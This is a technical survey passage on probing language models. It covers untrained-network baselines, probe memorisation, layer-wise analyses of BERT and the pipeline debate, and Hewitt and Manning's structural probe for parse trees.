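Averaged over all ten tasks, InferSent scored 1.7 points higher than the best random encoder. A skip-thought encoder that took about a month to train scored 0.4 points lower than the best random encoder, though this comparison isn't entirely fair because skip-thought used older word vectors. Wieting and Kiela recommend that a baseline have as many dimensions as the encoder it is compared with.

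### Four training objectives on the same sentences

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, used an untrained network to study individual words. They mainly asked which training task gives an LSTM the most grammatical information. Earlier comparisons had used networks trained on different texts, so nobody could separate the effect of the task from that of the data. Zhang and Bowman trained LSTMs on translation, language modelling, skip-thought and autoencoding with sentences from the same collection, up to 5 million for translation and 63 million for the others. Their untrained LSTM had random word vectors as well as random layers.

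Zhang and Bowman then trained MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units to predict 45 part-of-speech tags and 1,327 CCG supertags. Bidirectional language models did best. One trained on a million sentences reached 96.4% on parts of speech and 92.5% on supertags, slightly ahead of a translation model trained on 5 million (96.0% and 92.2%) and further ahead of a skip-thought model trained on 63 million (95.6% and 90.3%). They note that a language model, like a tagger, makes a prediction for every word, which may give it an advantage on these tasks.

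The probing data contained about 50,000 sentences. When Zhang and Bowman repeated the experiment with 10% and 1% of the training portion, the untrained network's position changed completely. In the table, "lookup" assigns each word its most frequent tag, and each network's result comes from its best LSTM layer.

| Probing data used | Parts of speech: lookup | Untrained | Best language model | Supertags: lookup | Untrained | Best language model |
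|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the untrained network improves on the lookup by more than half as much as the language model does on both tasks. With 1% of the data, the untrained network falls below the lookup, by 7 points on parts of speech and marginally on supertags. The language model scores only 2 points lower on parts of speech and 9 lower on supertags than it does with all the data.

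The amount of probing data can reverse a ranking. With the full set, the untrained network beat every autoencoder on both tasks. Taken alone, that result would suggest that learning to copy sentences teaches a network nothing about grammar. With 1% of the data, however, the best autoencoder layer reached 84.2% on parts of speech, compared with 79.5% for the best untrained layer.

### Were the probes memorising?

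Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that the probe memorised combinations of words. A random LSTM mixes the vectors of neighbouring words without discarding much, so its vector for "book" in "They book a table" contains traces of "They". Given enough labelled sentences, a probe can learn that "book" after "They" is a verb, as a separate fact about that pair of words. With few labelled sentences, the probe sees too few of the combinations that occur in the test data.

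The random word vectors below the LSTM layers show that a probe can memorise on this scale. They contain no information about grammar, but a probe trained on all the data scored 90.2% with them, about the same as the lookup, by learning the usual tag for each vector. With 1% of the data, these vectors also did better than the LSTM layers above them (79.5% against 74.5% on parts of speech). That fits the explanation, because a word has the same vector everywhere before the LSTM processes it and a different one in each context afterwards, which is harder to memorise.

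Zhang and Bowman tested the hypothesis more directly by training probes to predict a word's neighbours from its vector, choosing among roughly 1,000 words of medium frequency. For instance, a probe might receive the vector for the third word of a sentence and predict the first. All the trained networks did worse than the untrained one. Conneau and colleagues had found something similar for whole sentences. Their probe could identify a word in the sentence from the untrained BiLSTM-max in 88.8% of cases, but from the translation encoder in only 58.3%.

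The trained networks' advantage in tagging probably does not come from the probe recognising neighbouring words, since their vectors reveal less about those words than the untrained network's do and still yield better tags. With the untrained network, the probe may have relied on neighbouring words, since their identities were available to it and its accuracy collapsed when it had fewer examples, but neither finding shows this directly. The test also left out very frequent words such as "the", which reveal a good deal about the tag of the next word. It did not measure how much of the language model's 97.0% accuracy is due to memorisation, a question that researchers addressed with control tasks in 2019.

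### How many examples a comparison needs

If the amount of data can change the outcome, one would like to know how much to use. Common probing datasets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose a way to choose the number when comparing two set-ups, for example the same probe on BERT and on GloVe. The researcher first runs both on a small pilot dataset and notes the accuracies $R_1$ and $R_2$. Learning theory limits how far a probe's accuracy is likely to be from the best possible one after training on $n$ examples. Zhu and colleagues require that this margin be at most half the difference seen in the pilot:

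$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}} \le \frac{|R_1-R_2|}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{8\ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{(R_1-R_2)^2}$$

Here $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of different probes that the classifier's weights allow, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the limit does not hold. Halving the difference between the set-ups quadruples the data needed.

They checked the recommendations by simulation, counting a dataset as large enough if a statistical test detected the difference at least 80% of the time. On verb tense, 1,024 test sentences were too few to distinguish BERT from GloVe, but 4,096 were enough with 16,384 training sentences. The formula had recommended between 158,315 and 4.6 million training sentences, depending on the pilot. On swapped words, a linear probe and an MLP probe differed by about 1 or 2 points, similar to many published gaps between probes,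 and even 16,384 test sentences were not enough to establish a difference.

The simulations are more useful than the formula, which also contains a mistake. Zhu and colleagues count $2^{32} \times (D+1)$ possible probes for $D+1$ weights of 32 bits each, but the weights can be combined in $2^{32(D+1)}$ ways. For BERT's 768 dimensions, the correct count would make the recommendations about 350 times larger and therefore impractical.

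The procedure also increases training and test data in a fixed proportion. A larger test set only makes the measurement more precise, but a larger training set, as Zhang and Bowman found, gives the probe more to memorise and can change which representation scores higher. Using a fixed test set with several training sizes would separate the two effects.

### Untrained networks in recent work

Researchers have since extended the comparison to Transformers and to methods other than probing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, without labels, to reconstruct a layer's vectors from a small number of active units called latents. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one recognisable concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion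 parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each latent, then used the description to predict which words activate it. For the largest model, the descriptions were about as accurate for the random copies as for the original.

When Heap and colleagues gave a word a new random vector at each occurrence, accuracy fell almost to chance. The random copies had evidently preserved word identity, much as Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM did. Latents in the random copies mostly responded to one word or a few at every layer, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers. The average score did not reflect this effect of training. The experiments cover only one family of models.

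In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and kept part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) at or near its random starting values. On a test that predicts labels from individual latents, these SAEs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. A good result on that test is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses.

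Training can teach a network something useful even if probes score about the same on an untrained copy. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used probes to predict the chemical properties of molecules from a network that designs them. An untrained copy gave almost the same scores on 32,054 molecules, although only the trained network can design useful ones. The paper concludes that these probes are insensitive to what the network learned.

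In other cases the gap between trained and untrained models is wide. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the individual dimensions of three current language models, without training a classifier. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and copies with random weights scored between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The two may have been easier to tell apart because there was no classifier that could memorise, but the study used only one random copy of each model.

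A single random copy of a network can also score unusually high or low by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan found responses to photographs of people. Similarly, the paper reports that a probe detected sentiment in the vectors of a BERT with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. It proposes a formal test in which a trained network's score counts as a finding only if it stands out from the scores of randomised networks. When applied to probing, the test eliminated some findings and considerably reduced others.

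Current studies often use controls that need less computation. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the training labels, compresses each vector to 64 random combinations of its numbers, and trains a classifier on short letter sequences from the text. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw test questions during its training, requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the texts. Such text-only classifiers show whether a probe needs the model at all, but not whether it needs the model's training, because the vectors from a random network also carry information about the text.

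## Comparing layers, 2017 to 2019

A difference between two layers looks easier to interpret than a single probing score, because both layers share a network and training history and the experimenter can use the same probe on each, as Alain and Bengio had done for images. From 2017, researchers compared layers to find out whether language networks handle simple properties in their lower layers and complex ones higher up. In 2019 they found that BERT's layers seemed to follow the steps of a traditional language-processing program. Later studies largely confirmed the measurements, but researchers disagreed about what they mean.

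### Recurrent networks

The early comparisons looked at layers in translation models. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) found that the first layer of an LSTM translation network was consistently better than the second for part-of-speech tagging. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2019) added results on meaning, partly by using semantic tags, which are finer than part-of-speech tags. In "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", all three names have the same part-of-speech tag, but the semantic tags mark two of them as people and one as a place. The lower layers did better on parts of speech and word forms, and the higher layers did better on word meaning and links between distant words.

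*Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax* similarly found that higher layers of LSTMs encode more abstract syntax. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to phrases and suggested that the top layers of a language model may specialise too much in predicting the next word. The best layer for a probe is therefore not necessarily the last, and Liu and colleagues reported BERT's score at its best layer for each task.

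Zhang and Bowman compared the two layers of their untrained LSTM and found a reason to be cautious about concluding that training teaches a network to deal with grammar first and meaning later. The table gives accuracies in per cent when all the probing data is used. "Attention" means that the half of the network that produces the translation can use the vector of every source word, instead of only the final state.

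| Network | Parts of speech: layer 1 | Layer 2 | Supertags: layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.7 | 90.5 | 85.4 | 83.5 |
| Translation, no attention | 95.8 | 92.9 | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| Translation, with attention | 95.9 | 96.0 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Bidirectional language model | 96.7 | 96.9 | 93.0 | 93.1 |

In part-of-speech tagging, the untrained network scores 3.2 points lower at its second layer than at its first, and the translation network without attention scores 2.9 points lower. Zhang and Bowman concluded that the first layer's advantage may come from the architecture of stacked LSTMs rather than from the training task. A plausible reason is that a second random layer scrambles the vectors again, making it harder to recognise the word and therefore its usual tag.

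The gaps between layers also depend on how much data the probe receives. In the translation network with attention, the second layer leads by 0.6 points on supertags when the probe has all the data, but the first layer leads by 3.9 points when it has only 1%. Hewitt and Liang (2019) found in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that the ranking of ELMo's two layers also reverses after accounting for what the probe can memorise.

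Zhang and Bowman's test with neighbouring words suggests another reason why abstract properties turn up in higher layers. A word's immediate neighbours were easier to identify from the first layer, while words further away tended to be easier to identify from the second, especially in the untrained networks. Many properties that linguists consider abstract depend on distant words, so they might be easier to read from a higher layer because of that distance and not because they are abstract.

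### One probe for many tasks

Comparing tagging with coreference requires a probe that can do both. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) used a format they called edge probing, which turns every task into labelling one or two spans of consecutive words. The experimenter marks the spans in advance, so the probe doesn't have to find them.

Take the words "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", where the second span is what somebody eats. The task is semantic role labelling, which asks who did what to whom, and the correct label is the one for the thing affected. The probe first multiplies each word's vector $e_k$ by a learned matrix $A$. It then combines the words of a span into one vector,

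$$r = \sum_{k \in \text{span}} \alpha_k A e_k$$

where the weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1 and the probe computes them from the vectors themselves. In "strawberry ice cream" it could learn to give "cream" the largest weight. The probe joins the vectors of the two spans end to end, and an MLP outputs a separate probability for each possible label. It has no access to words outside the spans. If it needs to know something about the rest of the sentence, that information has to be in the vectors already.

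Tenney and colleagues probed four models, including ELMo, GPT, and both sizes of BERT. GPT is a 12-layer Transformer from OpenAI that predicts each word from those before it. For their main baseline, they applied the same probe to each model's context-free word vectors, the input to its first layer. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds.

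| Task | What the label describes | ELMo: input vectors | ELMo: full model | Larger BERT: input vectors | Larger BERT: full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | a word's class | 90.4 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | type of phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | type of link between a word and its head | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entities | person, organisation, date and so on | 92.0 | 95.6 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
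| Core semantic roles | who acts, who is affected | 73.6 | 92.6 | 76.3 | 94.6 |
| Other semantic roles | purpose, cause, negation and so on | 75.4 | 84.1 | 76.9 | 86.9 |
| Coreference | whether two expressions mean the same thing | 75.3 | 84.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Semantic proto-roles | such as whether the participant is aware of the event | 80.1 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Relations | such as cause and effect | 55.7 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 82.4 |

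Tenney and colleagues concluded that context helps mainly with syntax and less with meaning. Most of the ELMo results in the table fit this conclusion. Context adds about 15 points on constituents and under 5 on proto-roles. It adds 19 points on core semantic roles, which closely follow a sentence's grammar, and less than half as much on non-core roles. It adds only 6.3 points on parts of speech, but the input vectors already score 90.4, so this removes two-thirds of the remaining errors.

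Relations are the exception, since they concern meaning but gain the most. Many of them are easy to guess from a single word elsewhere in the sentence, such as "caused". When the researchers gave the baseline the sentence's words without their order, it closed more than 70% of its gap to ELMo. BERT fits the conclusion less well than ELMo does. It gains 15.7 points on coreference and 15.2 on dependencies, so the contrast between syntax and meaning may be more a feature of ELMo than of models that use context in general.

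Two further baselines show where ELMo's gains came from. The first kept ELMo's trained input vectors but put random layers above them. It did better than the input vectors alone, but training accounted for over 70% of the full model's gain. The second gave the probe a small window of input vectors around each word. One neighbour on either side closed 72% of the gap between the input vectors and the full model, and two closed 79%. The wider window matched ELMo on constituents but did less well on coreference, proto-roles and the non-core roles, so ELMo's contribution to these tasks, though small, comes largely from words further away.

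### Centre of gravity and expected layer

Edge probing treats a whole model as one source of vectors. For BERT and GPT, Tenney and colleagues had got better results when the probe could mix all the layers than when it received only the top layer and the input vectors. The most useful information was evidently between the input and the top layer. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used two measures to try to locate it.

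The mix is a weighted sum of the vectors that the layers compute for a word. With $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the vector of word $i$ at layer $\ell$, where layer 0 is the input, the probe receives

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s = \text{softmax}(a)$$

Training adjusts the numbers $a$ and the scaling factor $\gamma$ along with the rest of the probe, and the softmax makes the weights $s^{(\ell)}$ positive with a sum of 1. Each task has one set of weights, which applies to all sentences. The first measure, the centre of gravity, is the average layer number under these weights:

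$$\mathbb{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s^{(\ell)}$$

In a model with four layers above the input, weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 give a centre of gravity of 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.

The weights tell us which layers the probe draws on when it has all of them, but not how many it needs. If layers 2 and 3 contain the same information, the probe may divide the weight between them although one would do. For the second measure, the researchers therefore trained a series of probes. The first receives only layer 0, the next a mix of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full mix. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the improvement over the probe before it,

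$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$$

and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

Here are four invented tasks for a four-layer model:

| Task | Scores with layers 0, 0–1, 0–2, 0–3, 0–4 | Gains from layers 1 to 4 | Expected layer |
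|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 82, 88, 90, 90 | 12, 6, 2, 0 | 1.5 |
| B | 60, 64, 66, 70, 80 | 4, 2, 4, 10 | 3.0 |
| C | 60, 70, 70, 70, 80 | 10, 0, 0, 10 | 2.5 |
| D | 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2.5 |

For task A, the expected layer is (1·12 + 2·6 + 3·2 + 4·0) / 20 = 1.5. Task B gets half of its improvement from the top layer, so its expected layer is higher. Tasks C and D both have an expected layer of 2.5, although C gains nothing from layers 2 and 3 and D gains equally from every layer. An expected layer of 2.5 therefore doesn't mean that anything in particular happens around layers 2 and 3.

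### The pipeline claim

A traditional language-processing program works in stages. A tagger assigns parts of speech, a parser uses the tags to build a tree, and later components find entities, semantic roles and coreference. Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported that these tasks appeared in the same order in BERT, with part-of-speech tagging in the lower layers, followed by parsing, entities, semantic roles and coreference. They described each step as localised in a region of the network.

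They also pointed out that single sentences often depart from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the probes identify Toronto's role, as the party affected, by layer 2 or 3. The predicted entity type changes from a place to an organisation only over layers 3 to 7. Organisation is correct, since Toronto here is a sports team, but the role is settled before the entity type, contrary to the pipeline. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the label for "today" changes from common noun to proper noun over layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changes from a date to an organisation in layers 4 and 5. The researchers took such cases to mean that BERT can revise a low-level decision using higher-level information, which a program that ran strictly in stages could not do.

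### Late or merely spread out?

The most thorough criticism came from *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022), which re-analysed the published results for the 24-layer BERT. It found that the largest gain on each of the eight tasks came from one of the first four layers, and on six tasks from the first. A task such as coreference has a high expected layer because of many smaller gains in later layers.

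This makes the expected layer hard to interpret. If the gains on a task were spread evenly over 24 layers, its expected layer would be 12.5, while a task that gains mostly from the first few layers gets a much lower number. Coreference could therefore have a higher expected layer than tagging because its gains are more diffuse, even if no layer specialises in it. Niu and colleagues measured how far each task's gains departed from an even spread and found a correlation of −0.87 with the order of the pipeline, meaning that later tasks tend to have more evenly spread gains. The data fit a pipeline and an alternative equally well. In the alternative, syntax and meaning are both present in all layers, with meaning spread more evenly.

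The two measures don't fully agree either. The correlation with the order of the pipeline was 0.93 for the expected layer but only 0.32 for the centre of gravity. With eight tasks, a correlation of 0.32 could easily be due to chance.

A more technical problem is that gains can be negative. Each probe in the series can use everything the previous one could, so its score should never fall, but Niu and colleagues found frequent and substantial drops. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attributed these to overfitting. Negative gains distort the average. In a four-layer model with gains of 10, 0, 0 and −2, the expected layer is (10 − 8) / 8 = 0.25, although the lowest layer that could have contributed a gain is layer 1.

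Niu and colleagues also re-examined a similar claim about BERT from *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019). Using the ten tasks of Conneau and colleagues, Jawahar and colleagues had concluded that BERT captures surface properties in its bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. The surface tasks did peak in low layers, with sentence length at layer 3 and word content at layer 4. But the three syntactic tasks peaked between layers 6 and 9, and so did four of the five tasks classed as semantic. On the tense task, layers 6 and 11 differed by only 0.3 points. The classification is also debatable, since tense and number could just as well count as grammar.

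Differences this small may not hold from one run to the next. Niu and colleagues built a probe that assigns weights to layers and words separately for each sentence, and trained it with 20 random seeds on the same ten tasks. The layer with the greatest weight varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of more than two layers for tense. For detecting swapped words, that deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another. The words that received the most weight were much more stable. In the number tasks, for example, the probe favored the subject or object noun at almost every layer. These weights only indirectly show where information is, because the meaning of attention weights is disputed, but the instability would affect any study that trains one probe per layer and compares the best-performing layers.

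### The effect of distance

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, repeated the measurements on the 12-layer BERT with seven of the tasks. They confirmed the earlier results but suspected that part of the order came from context length, the distance from the beginning of the first span to the end of the last. Coreference often links distant expressions, while entity names are usually short. As they allowed longer examples, the expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations.

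Differences in example length can even reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose that dependencies have an expected layer of 4 for short examples and 7 for long ones, and entities have 5 and 8. Dependencies come earlier at both lengths. But if nine-tenths of the dependencies are long and nine-tenths of the entities are short, the averages are 6.7 for dependencies and 5.3 for entities, so dependencies seem to come later. Slobodkin and colleagues showed that BERT's actual values for these two tasks allow such a reversal.

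To compare tasks fairly, they imposed one task's distribution of lengths on both:

$$\text{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_c \big(\mathbb{E}_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_2] - \mathbb{E}_\Delta[\ell \mid c, t_1]\big)\, P(c \mid t_1)$$

Here $c$ is a range of context lengths, and $P(c \mid t_1)$ is the share of task $t_1$'s examples in that range. The result, called the natural direct effect, is the difference in expected layer that remains when length is the same. The correction increased the gap more than fiftyfold for one pair of tasks, a change of 1.24 layers, and reduced it by 86% for another. Choosing the lengths for each task freely could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

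Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and 196 is less than 4% of them, so most orders remain impossible whatever the lengths. Context length explains part of the order in BERT, but correcting for it does not always count against the traditional pipeline. For dependencies and entities, the pipeline's order, with parsing first, appears only when the tasks are compared at equal length.

### What can be said for the pipeline

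In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) probed a Dutch version of BERT and a multilingual one on four tasks in Dutch, and found roughly the same order in both. The mixing weights for tagging and parsing were also nearly the same on two collections of text from different genres, so they are not specific to one dataset.

The same study shows that "localised" is too strong a word, because part-of-speech tagging did not happen at any single layer, even though the overall score had a clear peak. De Vries and colleagues trained a tagging probe on each of the 13 levels of both models, including the input. All 26 probes were right on 85% of the test words, so the comparison of layers depended on the remaining 1,720. For classes with fixed membership, such as pronouns and determiners, accuracy rose for about six layers and then held steady. Accuracy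 on verbs kept improving for longer than accuracy on nouns. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to tell apart in the later layers.

BERT's last layer has to predict particular words, which may explain the decline near the top. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the model loses some of its generalisations as it turns its vectors back into words. A probe for grammatical categories would then do worse there, but this would not mean that the model had finished processing grammar several layers earlier.

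These results support a modest version of the claim, that on average a probe needs fewer of BERT's layers for properties of single words and short phrases than for relations between distant expressions. They don't show that BERT works in stages, each using the result of the one before, because the centre of gravity and the expected layer measure only what a probe can extract at each depth, not whether later layers use it.

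### Word identity and inflection in newer models

Most of this evidence comes from BERT, and language models have changed a good deal since. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They compared a word's lexeme with its inflection. The lexeme is the dictionary word it belongs to, so "walk" and "walked" share one. The inflection is its grammatical form, such as the past tense in "walked" and "jumped".

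A linear probe recovered the lexeme with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers of the English models, but accuracy fell in deeper layers. The fall was steepest in Turkish, from 95% to 25%. Accuracy for inflection stayed high in all layers, at 90% to 100% in English and about 80% to 90% in Turkish.

Li and Subramani also reported selectivity, a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy when every word form has a random label. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 at all depths for inflection, but close to zero for lexemes. They interpret the low figure as a sign that the high accuracy on lexemes mostly reflects surface correlations.

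However, near-zero selectivity is hard to avoid on this task. A word form nearly always belongs to one lexeme, so a probe that recognises "walked" can predict its lexeme, and can learn a random label for it in the same way. Selectivity would therefore be near zero even if the representation identified every word perfectly. The fall in accuracy with depth is more informative, though Li and Subramani note that there are far more lexemes than inflections and that rare words cause many of the errors. Part of the contrast may therefore arise because lexemes are harder to predict.

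The flat curve for inflection is consistent with the pipeline, which would place such a simple property near the bottom. A property that is available from the first layer onwards has a low expected layer, because the higher layers add nothing to the score. A low expected layer therefore does not show that the information is confined to the low layers, and in these models it is still present at the top.

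A flat accuracy curve can also hide large changes between layers. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a handful of directions account for nearly all the variation among the vectors in the middle layers. Li and Subramani trace this to a few dimensions with very large values, which reach about 8,000 in the smaller Qwen model, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama. The probes for inflection remain accurate in these layers, so their scores alone would make the middle layers of Qwen look much like those of Llama.

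## Probing for whole parse trees, 2019 to 2021

Edge probing gives the probe the spans in advance, so even perfect scores would not show that a model's vectors contain the structure of a whole sentence. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for complete dependency trees in ELMo and BERT by measuring distances between word vectors. Their probe recovered about four-fifths of the links between words, and later papers often cited the result as evidence that the models had learned syntax. Critics asked whether the probe used the right metric, whether models have to encode syntax linearly, and how much of its score came from word meanings.

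### Why a tree is harder than a label

A linear probe needs a row of weights for every possible label, and there are far too many possible parse trees to give each one a row. Even if we ignore the direction and type of the links, $n$ words can form $n^{n-2}$ different trees, which is 125 for five words and 100 million for ten.

The links in a tree must also connect every word without forming a loop. Liu and colleagues' probe judged each pair of words separately, so it could not guarantee this. A more complex probe could, but it would then be harder to tell how much of the tree was in the vectors. Peters, Neumann and colleagues had extracted phrase structure from language models in 2018, but Hewitt and Manning objected that the probe used in that work was complex and therefore tested a less concrete claim about how the vectors encode the tree.

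Their own solution uses the number of links between two words in the parse tree. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The words "store" and "was" are next to each other in the sentence but four links apart in the tree, while "chef" is one link from "was". These distances determine the whole tree, because two words are directly linked exactly when their distance is 1. Distances can also be measured between vectors, so one can check whether they match the distances in the tree.

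### From vectors to a tree

Word vectors contain much besides syntax, and their plain distances are unlikely to match a tree. The structural probe therefore applies a linear map $B$, a matrix of weights, before measuring the squared distance between the vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

Training adjusts $B$, and nothing else, so that this number comes as close as possible to $d_T(w_i,w_j)$, the number of links between the two words in the correct tree:

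$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i<j}\left|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\right|$$

The outer sum runs over the training sentences. Dividing by the square of the sentence length $|s|$ keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating the sum. For a new sentence, the experimenter computes the distance between every pair of words and finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.

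Take "They book a table" again, whose links are They–book, book–table and a–table. Suppose that a model has vectors of only three numbers:

- They: (0, 0, 4)
- book: (1, 0, 0)
- a: (2, 1, 3)
- table: (1, 1, 0)

The third number might reflect how common a word is, which is unrelated to this tree. Let $B$ be the map that keeps the first two numbers and drops the third.

| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance before $B$ | Squared distance after $B$ |
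|---|---|---|---|
| They – book | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| They – a | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| They – table | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| book – a | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| book – table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a – table | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Before the map, the minimum spanning tree consists of book–table (1), They–a (6) and a–table (10), which wrongly attaches "They" to "a". After the map, the tree consists of the three pairs at distance 1, which are the correct links. The probe still overestimates the distance between "They" and "a" by 2, so this sentence contributes 2/16 = 0.125 to the loss. A third dimension would remove the error, since all six distances are exact with "a" at (1, 1, 1) and the other words at height 0.

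Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones but did not explain why. Coenen and colleagues later gave a geometrical explanation. In a parse tree, a verb with three dependents is one link from each of them, and the dependents are two links from each other. With plain distances, two dependents can be two units apart only if they lie on exactly opposite sides of the verb, so a third cannot fit. With squared distances, the three links only need to be at right angles to each other, because by Pythagoras' theorem the squares of perpendicular steps add up. A perfect fit for $n$ words then takes $n-1$ dimensions.

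The distances do not show which of two linked words depends on the other, so a separate probe is trained to recover each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root of the tree. The deeper word of a linked pair is the dependent. The probe learns a map under which the squared length of a word's vector matches the word's depth. In the example, "book" has depth 0, "They" and "table" have depth 1, and "a" has depth 2.

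### Scores for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probes on the Penn Treebank. They reported the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), which is the percentage of correct links, ignoring direction and punctuation. They also reported the rank correlation between predicted and true distances across all pairs of words (DSpr). The last column gives the share of sentences in which the depth probe found the root.

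| Source of the tree | UUAS | DSpr | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain linking each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's input vectors, no context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Average of input vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Untrained LSTM layer above the input vectors | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
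| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| Larger BERT, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

Almost half the links in English join neighbouring words, so a chain linking each word to the next is a strong baseline. ELMo's input vectors do much worse than the chain because they contain no information about position. For example, two occurrences of "the" have a distance of zero, so the probe links them to each other. Probing the input vectors still identifies the root in over half the sentences, presumably because main verbs are often recognisable without context.

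The untrained layer scores 10.9 points above the chain. Hewitt and Manning inspected its trees and found mostly chains with simple deviations. Trained ELMo scores another 17.2 points higher, which is good evidence that training matters. The evidence is less direct for BERT because the untrained layer was an LSTM, not a Transformer.

Probes for parse trees work best on BERT's middle layers, at layer 7 of the 12-layer model and layers 15 and 16 of the 24-layer model. In ELMo, they work best on the lower of the two LSTM layers.

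Hewitt and Manning tested the strict claim that a single linear map makes the distances between all pairs of words follow the parse tree, although they expected a deep neural probe to parse more accurately. If the claim holds, it could help to explain how models make a verb agree with its subject when other nouns come between them, since the subject is closer to the verb in the tree. The blog post illustrates this with four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe kept the subject and verb close together in all four, although it made other mistakes, such as linking "the" to a verb.

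### How many dimensions, and whose trees

A full-sized $B$ for the larger BERT has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or over a million weights. Hewitt and Manning limited the number of rows, and with it the rank, to see how many dimensions the probe needed. Accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 rows, so the trees take up a small part of the space, as far as this probe can detect.

All three models needed about the same number of dimensions, which Hewitt and Manning found curious. Fitting the parse tree of a 40-word sentence perfectly takes 39 dimensions whichever model supplies the vectors, so the number needed may depend more on the length of the sentences than on any property of ELMo or BERT.

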